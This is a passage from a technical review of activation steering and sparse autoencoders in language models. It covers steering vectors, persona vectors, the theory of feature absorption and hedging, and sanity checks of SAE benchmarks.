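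Function vectors partly encode the set of possible answers, such as capital cities, but Todd and colleagues could not rebuild a working vector from that information alone. Adding some vectors together triggered a more complex task. Task vectors are similar, but researchers take them directly from the residual stream without looking for particular attention heads, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains.

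Function vectors can be built from different sets of attention heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects the heads whose output on task prompts differs most from their average output on ordinary text. On one task, this method and the original one agreed on only two of ten heads, yet both produced vectors with some effect. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports being unable to get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 models.

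### Adding, clamping and projecting out

Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, including activations that already show the behaviour strongly. Clamping instead sets the activation's component along v to a fixed value. Projecting out sets that component to zero. If t is the desired dot product with v, both follow from one formula:

h′ = h + ((t − h·v) / (v·v)) v

In the running example, v·v is 10. The cheerful average, (4, 1), has a dot product of 11 with v, so 11 is a natural target for clamping.

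| Operation | Starting from (2, 2) | Starting from (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5v | (3.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Clamp to t = 11 | (4.1, 1.3) | (4.3, 1.9) |
| Project out, t = 0 | (0.8, 2.4) | (1, 3), no change |

Researchers often test whether a model needs a direction by projecting it out, which sets the activations' component along that direction to zero, but zero is not always neutral. Here it is close to the gloomy average, whose dot product with v is 1. In a real model, both sets of examples might lie far from zero on the same side, in which case projecting out would move activations to a region where neither set occurs.

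A one-sided clamp changes an activation only when it leaves a chosen range. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how Lu and colleagues computed a direction that separates a chatbot's usual assistant character from about 275 other roles, such as bard or trickster. Long emotional conversations can pull the model away from the assistant end. Whenever the component along this direction fell below a threshold, the researchers raised it to the threshold. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the values they recorded, which reduced harmful replies with little loss of ability.

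### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the coefficient

The user has to choose where to steer and how strongly. Middle layers are the usual starting point. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 Chat and found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 of the 13B model. A vector from layer 13 also worked when added at some other layers, but its effect dropped steeply from about layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by that layer. In GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues' wedding vector produced the most wedding-related text when added at layer 6.

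Using the same default layer for every concept can make a good steering vector seem ineffective. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer varies considerably from one concept to another. Before any steering, they propose measuring how closely the difference vectors for the pairs of examples agree in direction, using their average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). In the two-dimensional example, pairing the answers in order gives differences of (2, 0) and (4, −2), with a cosine of 0.89. Layers with high agreement were much more likely to allow effective steering. Searching only the 15 best-ranked layers cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40% on average across three model families.

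The choice of tokens matters both when researchers record activations and when they add the steering vector. Robertson and colleagues got better steering from activations averaged over the model's whole reply, but the last token of the prompt was a better guide to which layer to use. Turner and colleagues added the vector only at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added it at every token after the prompt. Because the second method adds the vector again at each new token, a coefficient that suits one method could be far too weak or too strong for the other.

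Coefficients are also hard to compare because papers scale their vectors differently. The vector (3, −1) has a length of about 3.2, so a coefficient of 0.5 moves an activation by about 1.6. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) first scales each vector to length one, so the same coefficient moves the activation by only 0.5. Activations also usually get longer in later layers, so a push of fixed size is relatively weaker there. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by expressing the coefficient as a fraction of the average activation length at the layer.

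Researchers find a coefficient by trial and error. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried whole numbers from 1 to 5 at two layers and had a language model score replies to five questions. They kept the setting with the strongest style among those whose coherence averaged at least 75 out of 100, then tried nearby coefficients in steps of 0.1.

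### Measuring whether steering worked

The simplest way to measure the effect of steering is by the change in the probability of an answer. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 new multiple-choice questions per behaviour. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes, one question asked whether the model would agree to use more slang. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 after adding the vector and 0.56 after subtracting it.

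Choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test is very different from writing a reply, so researchers also have a language model rate free-form answers. On this measure, Panickssery and colleagues' vectors moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction, including sycophancy, for which a multiple-choice test alone would have understated the vector's effect. In one example from the 7B model, a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. The model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

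Stronger steering tends to damage the text. Turner and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Steering raised the success rate from 42% to 67%, but it also raised the text's perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it) from 6.1 to 15.2 and made the continuations less relevant to the review.

To check whether a steered model has kept its abilities, researchers use standard tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. These tests can miss serious damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards six character traits. For all traits but one, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was strong enough to make the models' replies incoherent. Multiple-choice answers are short, so errors may have little chance to build up.

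Some studies combine several measures into one score. Yang and colleagues used a rule from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, in which a judge rates the target concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so a fluent reply that ignores the question scores zero. They also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. Stronger steering generally caused more side effects, and no steering method produced more of the target concept than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

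Two controls help show that the vector caused a change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run with a steering coefficient of zero to reveal any differences caused by the software. Yang and colleagues build a vector after shuffling their examples between the two sets, to see how much effect any vector built this way would have. Even with good controls, an average can hide inputs on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect, so Braun measures reliability separately from the size of the effect.

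### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate most of these steps for character traits. The user supplies only a trait and a short description, such as "humorous: playful joking". As Izawa and colleagues describe the method, a language model then writes a set of questions and five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The target model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 replies.

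In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' version, a second language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard replies that fail either test, because the model does not always follow its instructions and a serious reply in the humorous set would weaken the contrast. They then average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining reply. The persona vector is the difference between the two sets' averages.

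Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer and settled on layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B for most traits and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. They added the vector at every token of the reply. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the trait grew steadily with the coefficient. For sycophancy, the replies went from mildly agreeable to absurdly flattering.

The textbook also describes a study in which Feng and colleagues made ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. For nine of them, the model's score on the trait changed almost linearly with the coefficient. Vectors for opposite traits, such as outgoing and solitary, pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised openness by only 0.20 and extraversion by 1.13. The direction of these changes fits the linear representation hypothesis, but their relative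 sizes do not.

Researchers can also use a persona vector to predict how strongly a reply will show the trait, by measuring the activation's component along the vector at the last token of the prompt. They can use the same measurement to find training examples that would shift a model's character. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that the weights do not have to shift as far in that direction to fit the data. Once the vector is removed, the trait is weaker than it would have been if the model had been fine-tuned without it.

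Later work has found limits to this method. Subbiah and colleagues applied it to 36 writing preferences. Formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to produce in both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. They suggest that steering works best on qualities that affect a whole text, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. Steering for emoji worked well only in Qwen, and steering for onomatopoeia only in Llama, so success on one model did not reliably predict success on the other.

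Izawa and colleagues found that replies became incoherent sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They traced the traits they studied largely to three attention heads in a single layer of each model, layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. Steering only those heads produced the traits with much less loss of coherence than steering the whole residual stream.

However, a persona vector can still work after the same model has been trained much further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from saved copies of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour barely became steerable by the end. The earliest vectors could steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3, which is still well above the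 near-zero value expected by chance. The researchers found similar results when they extracted new vectors from Apertus 8B, a multilingual model with different training data.

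## Theory: when features can be recovered and when adding a vector should work

Both methods assume that an activation is a sum of feature directions. Even if that is exactly true, an SAE can learn the wrong directions, and adding a correct direction to an activation can have an unexpected effect. Theory helps separate failures that better training might fix from those inherent in the problem.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from the wrong dictionary

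Training an SAE is a form of dictionary learning, which means finding a set of directions that can rebuild many vectors using only a few directions for each. Tillmann (2014) proved in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* that finding the dictionary that gives the sparsest representations is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works on every dataset. Even getting close to the best sparsity is hard. These are worst-case results, and gradient descent may still do well on the activations of a real language model.

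Even when the dictionary is known, several sparse codes may also fit an activation equally well. Whether there is only one depends on the dictionary's spark, which *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) defines as the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If a code has fewer active latents than half the spark, no other code is as sparse. The three arrows from the earlier examples have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three add up to zero. Only codes with one active latent are therefore guaranteed to be unique. For instance, d₁ + d₂ uses two latents but equals −d₃, which uses one.

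Randomly chosen directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small would have a spark of 769, enough for the guarantee to cover up to 384 active latents. A single pair of opposite directions lowers the spark to 2, and the guarantee then doesn't cover even one active latent. Most SAEs don't allow negative strengths, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites evidence that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite latents.

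If the dictionary has to be learned too, the examples must also be varied enough to rule out other dictionaries. One guarantee in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) assumes a number of examples that grows with the number of ways to choose the active latents. With 40 of 4,096 latents active, that is more than 10⁹⁶ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover any feasible training run at this size.

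Nelson and colleagues looked for conditions that researchers could check on a trained SAE. They call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and the same latent strengths, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They first showed that a stable dictionary is not enough, by constructing one for which any continuous sparse encoder has a rival that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. They then proved that two runs will nearly agree if four conditions hold:

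- The reconstruction error is low.
- The latents active on any two inputs, taken together, point in sufficiently different directions. Formally, decoding any combination of them must roughly preserve its length.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.
- The strengths of the active latents vary enough.

An ordinary TopK SAE did not meet this standard. Across runs on Pythia 160M, matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40% (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either). A more powerful encoder reduced the reconstruction error by about a tenth, but the overlap fell to 38%. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also found a variant that reconstructs artificial data better without learning the true features.

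### How overlapping features shrink and vanish

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what an ideal SAE would learn if the superposition hypothesis were true. In their model, a list x of true feature strengths produces the activation Wx, where each column of W is a feature's direction. The SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. For overlapping features that form opposite pairs or regular polygons, they give Wᵀ as an optimal encoder. The latent strengths are then

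z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Each latent reads its own feature's strength minus interference from the features that overlap with it. The three-arrow SAE described earlier is a case of this formula. Two of Cui and colleagues' examples show the consequences:

| Arrangement of three features | True strengths | Latent strengths | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alone, two in opposite directions | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | Exact |
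| Three arrows 120 degrees apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | Inexact |

In the first row, the reconstruction is perfect, but the strongest feature has shrunk to 0.2 and another has vanished. No encoder could fix this, because opposite features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as a single feature with strength 0.2. In the second row, a better encoder could have avoided part of the loss. Subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so the encoder could have returned 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the activation exactly.

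Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, so that features practically never occur together. Even with 200 independent features that are each absent 99% of the time, about 60% of activations contain at least two. But co-occurring features interfere little with recovery if their directions barely overlap, so recovery can be approximately right well before this limit.

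The proof has a gap because the analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty. A ReLU SAE with two latents per dimension can rebuild any activation exactly, using one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. This dictionary has zero loss whatever the features are, so Wᵀ cannot be optimal in the three-arrow case, where it leaves an error. The examples correctly describe what the encoder Wᵀ does, but they don't show that training would find it. Ruling out the uninformative solution requires a constraint on sparsity.

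Cui and colleagues partly address this by weighting reconstruction error more heavily in dimensions that seem to carry one feature than in those where many interfere. Since the true features are unknown, they use variance as a rough guide. On Pythia 160M, this raised the average interpretability score, which measures how well a latent's description predicts its activity, by 3.8 percentage points. Reweighting cannot restore feature strengths that have already cancelled in the activation, because it only changes how much each error counts in training.

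### Feature absorption

Nelson and colleagues' third condition fails when one feature never occurs without another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" is the child of a feature for "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the sparsity penalty then favours a misleading dictionary.

Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's, both of length one and at right angles. The activation is p when the parent occurs alone and p + c when both occur. An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs p + c with two strengths of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the child's latent instead points along the unit vector (p + c)/√2, it reconstructs p + c alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the second because its penalty is lower.

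The parent's latent now has to stay off whenever the child is present. Its encoder row can do this by changing from p to p − c:

(p − c)·p = 1

(p − c)·(p + c) = 0

Training can reach this arrangement gradually. If the child's latent takes over a fraction δ of the parent, the L1 penalty for p + c is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but training still favors this arrangement because it uses one latent where two were needed before.

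The result is a latent that appears to detect "starts with S" but has arbitrary exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found one in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a separate latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only slightly aligned with a probe for "starts with S", but it was active about five times as strongly as the main latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the first letter, but ablating it after removing its component along the probe's direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the latent had absorbed the letter feature. The researchers found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested.

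A large enough penalty can also make the separate child directions disappear. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider k active children, each made of a shared parent direction plus its own component of length α. Separate child latents reconstruct the activation exactly but incur a total penalty of λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. A single parent latent incurs a penalty of λ and leaves a squared error of α²k, so its total loss is lower when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

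### Feature hedging

Absorption happens even when an SAE has enough latents for every feature. When it has too few, a different distortion appears, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. A latent that should represent one feature mixes in part of another feature that has no latent of its own, because this reduces the average reconstruction error.

In one example, the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, and the SAE has a single latent. Pointing the latent exactly at the parent gives an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to about 0.07, because the latent then captures part of the child whenever both occur, though it reconstructs parent-only inputs slightly worse. Any correlation between features can cause this, even without a hierarchy. If two features occur together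 less often than chance, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other.

A wider SAE has less hedging but more opportunities for absorption, so there may be no width that avoids both. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging on Gemma 2 2B by adding latents to a trained SAE and checking how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. Hedging fell sharply as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries are especially prone to hedging.

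### Why steering starts out linear

Steering doesn't require a complete dictionary, only a direction that changes the output in the desired way. Let s(h) be a score computed from the activation h, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request. If the later layers respond smoothly, a small push has the effect

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α ∇s(h)·v

The gradient ∇s(h) gives the rate at which the score changes with each entry of h. For small coefficients, doubling α therefore doubles the effect, and adding two steering vectors produces the sum of their separate effects. This holds for any smooth network, so a linear response to weak steering is poor evidence that the model stores the concept as a direction.

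The gradient also depends on h, so the same vector can raise the score on one prompt, leave it unchanged on another and lower it on a third. As α grows, the gradient changes and the approximation fails. Hewitt's vector, which steers towards four different tasks at four coefficients, is an extreme case.

A linear effect on log-odds also looks curved on a plot of probability. If each unit of α adds 1 to the log-odds, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%.

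### Why a coefficient does not carry over

Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward block. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. This removes the original length, so the block's output depends only on the vector's direction.

Suppose a steering vector adds a push of length 10 at right angles to the activation. The angle through which the activation turns is arctan(10 / activation length):

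| Length of the activation | Length of the push | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 27° |
| 200 | 10 | 3° |
| 200 | 100 | 27° |

The same coefficient can therefore have a strong effect in one model and a negligible one in another. Rescaling also weakens the original activation. If the added vector turns the activation by 27 degrees, the original contributes 89% as much to the next block's input as it did before.

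*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured the coefficient at which steering reached half its full effect. It was about 5 for Llama 3.1 8B, 33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2,320 for Gemma 3 12B. Moving from ordinary chat to a tool-using agent raised the coefficient by about a fifth in Llama and lowered it by 38% in Gemma. Differences in activation length did not explain these shifts, so correcting for length would not always be enough.

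### What happens as steering gets stronger

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out the effect of adding a difference-of-means vector in a simplified language model. The model has learned its training data perfectly and computes token scores directly from the activation, with no normalisation or further layers. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains only one concept.

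For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in the contexts that show the target concept minus its average in the contrasting ones. Steering changes the token's probability from P(z) to

P_α(z) = P(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ P(y) e^(αM(y))

where the sum runs over every token y. The table applies this to three invented tokens in a model steered towards joy.

| Coefficient α | "fine", M = 0 | "happy", M = 1 | "ecstatic", M = 2 |
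|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | under 1% | 6% | 94% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as steering strength increases, most tokens become more likely and then less likely, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier. Even a word that fits the concept, such as "happy", eventually becomes less likely because probability shifts to "ecstatic". The total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. There may therefore be a useful middle range of strengths where the concept is common but the model is not yet limited to a few extreme words.

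They also show that the model's average prediction error on its training data rises in proportion to α² when α is small. The first-order change is zero because the perfectly trained model is already at its lowest error. The benefit of weak steering is roughly proportional to α, so halving a small coefficient roughly halves the benefit but cuts the added error to about a quarter.

Real transformers have normalisation, which limits the effect of very strong steering. If researchers add the vector at every position, the final scores approach those of the normalised steering vector alone as steering gets stronger. The prompt then has no influence on the next token, and the prediction error levels off. In tests on eleven language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the rise and fall in token probabilities, and damage that grew quadratically at first and later levelled off. Concept probability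 mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where strong steering made the model produce punctuation.

### When the best direction depends on the prompt

Some versions of the linear representation hypothesis place independent concepts at right angles, so that steering one leaves the others alone. Superposition rules out this arrangement. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still represents concepts as linear directions but allows them to overlap.

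Under this hypothesis, each prompt has an axis running from its current activation to the activation it would have if the output expressed the target concept. A steering vector averaged over other examples usually points partly along this axis and partly sideways. The sideways part can help or hinder, depending on whether it contains more of the target concept or of competing ones. The helpful and unhelpful directions form sectors around the axis, which gives the hypothesis its name.

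Once we know the axis, we can calculate the size of the vector's perpendicular component but not its effect, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector when there are more concepts than dimensions. The same ambiguity affects dictionary learning.

Experiments on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B fit part of this account. Shrinking the sideways part delayed the target concept's appearance but kept the text coherent at higher coefficients. Prompts with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.03). The hypothesis predicts this, but so would many other explanations of why prompts differ. Finding the axis also requires an example of the same prompt with the concept already expressed, so the method can't easily predict which prompts will respond to steering.

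Adding a vector can also fail when a representation is curved. Suppose the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle. If we take the vector from Monday to Tuesday and add it to Thursday, the activation moves about 18 degrees back towards Wednesday and ends up 76% farther from the centre than before. Rotating by a seventh of a turn would advance every day by one, but no single added vector can do this. SAEs can still approximate such a shape, which Nelson and colleagues describe as covering a curved surface with flat patches. Several latents may then represent pieces of one continuous feature.

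### Which assumptions depend on the architecture

The arguments about dictionaries apply to any set of vectors, whether they come from a transformer, a state-space model or an image network. The arguments depend on how sparse the features are, which features occur together and how much their directions overlap. A new architecture could change all of these, but absorption would remain a risk wherever one feature implies another.

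The first-order argument for steering assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as the vector is added. In a mixture-of-experts model, adding the vector can change which experts are chosen, and the output may then jump in a way that the gradient does not capture. The approximation still works while the choice of experts stays the same.

The limit for very strong steering depends on the model having residual connections and applying normalisation before each block and before the final scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof covers transformers with ordinary feed-forward blocks or mixtures of experts. It does not cover state-space layers, though the reasoning should extend to them if their outputs stay bounded when their inputs are normalised. Models that place normalisation elsewhere, or use none, need a separate analysis.

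## Tests of sparse autoencoders against known answers and random baselines

In theory, an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong dictionary. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers train SAEs on data whose true features they know. They also compare trained SAEs with baselines that had little chance to learn any features, and check whether separate training runs produce the same latents.

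### Synthetic activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. They then measured how close each true feature was to the nearest decoder direction.

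In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about three in a million activations to six in a hundred, which is closer to the uneven pattern in language models.

| Result | Equal frequencies | Varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs | about 0.67 | about 0.71 |
| Features these three recovered | almost none | 7–9% |
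| Features a TopK SAE recovered | 99.9% | 43% |

With equal frequencies, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. The researchers suggest that TopK did better because it limits the number of active latents on each activation, which leaves less room for training to produce an alternative dictionary.

When some features occurred more often than others, the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. This helps explain how they could miss most features and still reconstruct the data fairly well, since the most common 8% of features in this dataset account for just over half of all feature occurrences.

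The test is hard because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere strongly. By a rough calculation, if an encoder had all 3,200 true directions and activated the 20 features with the largest dot products, only about a third of those 20 would be present. TopK's result with equal frequencies shows that training can still find the right directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to be more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees of parents and children, like "starts with S" and "short" in the absorption example. Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

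The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and scores it by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.97. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

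The matching pursuit SAE is the variant mentioned earlier that reconstructs better without learning the true features. It chooses its latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but matched the features even less well, because they exploited accidental overlaps between features.

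An F1 of 0.88 is not directly comparable with a recovery rate of 7–9%, because F1 does not count features that have no latent, and interference is much weaker with 34 active features in 768 dimensions. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench with an L0 of 20, TopK again came closest to the true features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 against 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Matryoshka came last in this run, so the ranking of SAE types can depend on the training settings or the measure.

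A sparse autoencoder's failure on synthetic data is informative because the data satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by design, so curved features cannot explain the failure. Success is weaker evidence about language models, because benchmark designers have to guess how many features a real model has and how strongly they are correlated.

### Known answers inside trained networks

The Othello model described earlier provides a test on a trained network, because simple probes can read the state of each square from its activations. In a 2024 report cited in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), Robert Huben found individual SAE latents for only 9 of 180 board-state features.

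However, board games may be an unfair test. SAEs are designed to find features that are usually absent, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that useful concepts in a board game need not be rare. An Othello square stays occupied once a player fills it, so its state is relevant for the rest of the game. They also describe a chess experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained model than from one with random weights.

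Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina built a language model with known components against which an SAE's features can be checked. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output on any token. The output is therefore a sum of eight vectors from a known list of 8,192, which is the structure an SAE assumes. The neurons are also much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction error.

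An SAE with 8,192 latents, eight of them active per token, learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the true vectors. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but was still far from the right dictionary. A transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input, reached 0.71. Its task is harder, but it may rule out dictionaries that fit the outputs without reflecting how the block computes them. Changing the sparsity level or using BatchTopK or Matryoshka variants did not raise the SAE's score above 0.47. The model is tiny, so the exact scores may not carry over to larger ones.

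### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

For ordinary language models, there is no answer key. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore asked whether trained SAEs score better than SAEs with parts that cannot learn. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change, so training can only adjust when each latent is active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
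- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Several standard tests compared SAEs with baselines, all trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The interpretability score again measures how well automated descriptions predict a latent's activity. In the probing test, a probe has to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from the single most relevant latent. In the editing test, researchers change latents to try to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still saying that people there speak French.

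The best baseline scores were close to those of trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But different baselines achieved the probing and editing scores, as these averages over three runs on Gemma show:

| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
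| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons on the two models. It was significantly better at probing in 21 of them and at editing in 20. The researchers still conclude that the standard scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They are criticizing how the field evaluates SAEs, not the method itself.

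The soft-frozen baseline is also only partly random, because each latent can still learn a good part of a feature's direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores therefore depend fairly little on the decoder directions, but this baseline cannot show that random directions work as well as learned ones.

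On Llama, the editing test barely separated a working SAE from a broken one, so we can learn little about either SAE from similar scores on it. One frozen-decoder baseline explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.49 for editing, compared with 0.53 for the fully trained SAE.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Those results leave open whether the SAEs or the tests are at fault. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the tests, which come from SAEBench, a widely used suite. One experiment made two controls by damaging a good SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The first kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. The second had random weights and a threshold that kept L0 about the same.

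| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability because those tests depend only on when latents are active. An SAE with a frozen random decoder can do well on them largely because its encoder is still trained and the decoder's directions don't affect the scores. An SAE with entirely random weights did worse on every test, although its probing score of 0.74 could easily be mistaken for a weak but meaningful result.

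Chanin also checked whether the scores track how well an SAE's dictionary matches the true features, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and a perfect one built from the true features. Probing did reasonably well. On tasks that combined features the SAE could represent with features it had no room for, the probing score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with dictionary accuracy when the probe used 16 latents. On single-feature tasks, however, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, even though their dictionaries differed widely in accuracy.

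Two other tests in the suite did badly. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a spurious cue, such as gender when classifying professions. This test ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents deleted, better dictionaries tended to score lower. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one profession leaves the classifiers for other professions intact. At its usual setting, its scores barely correlated with dictionary accuracy. Chanin advises against using either test.

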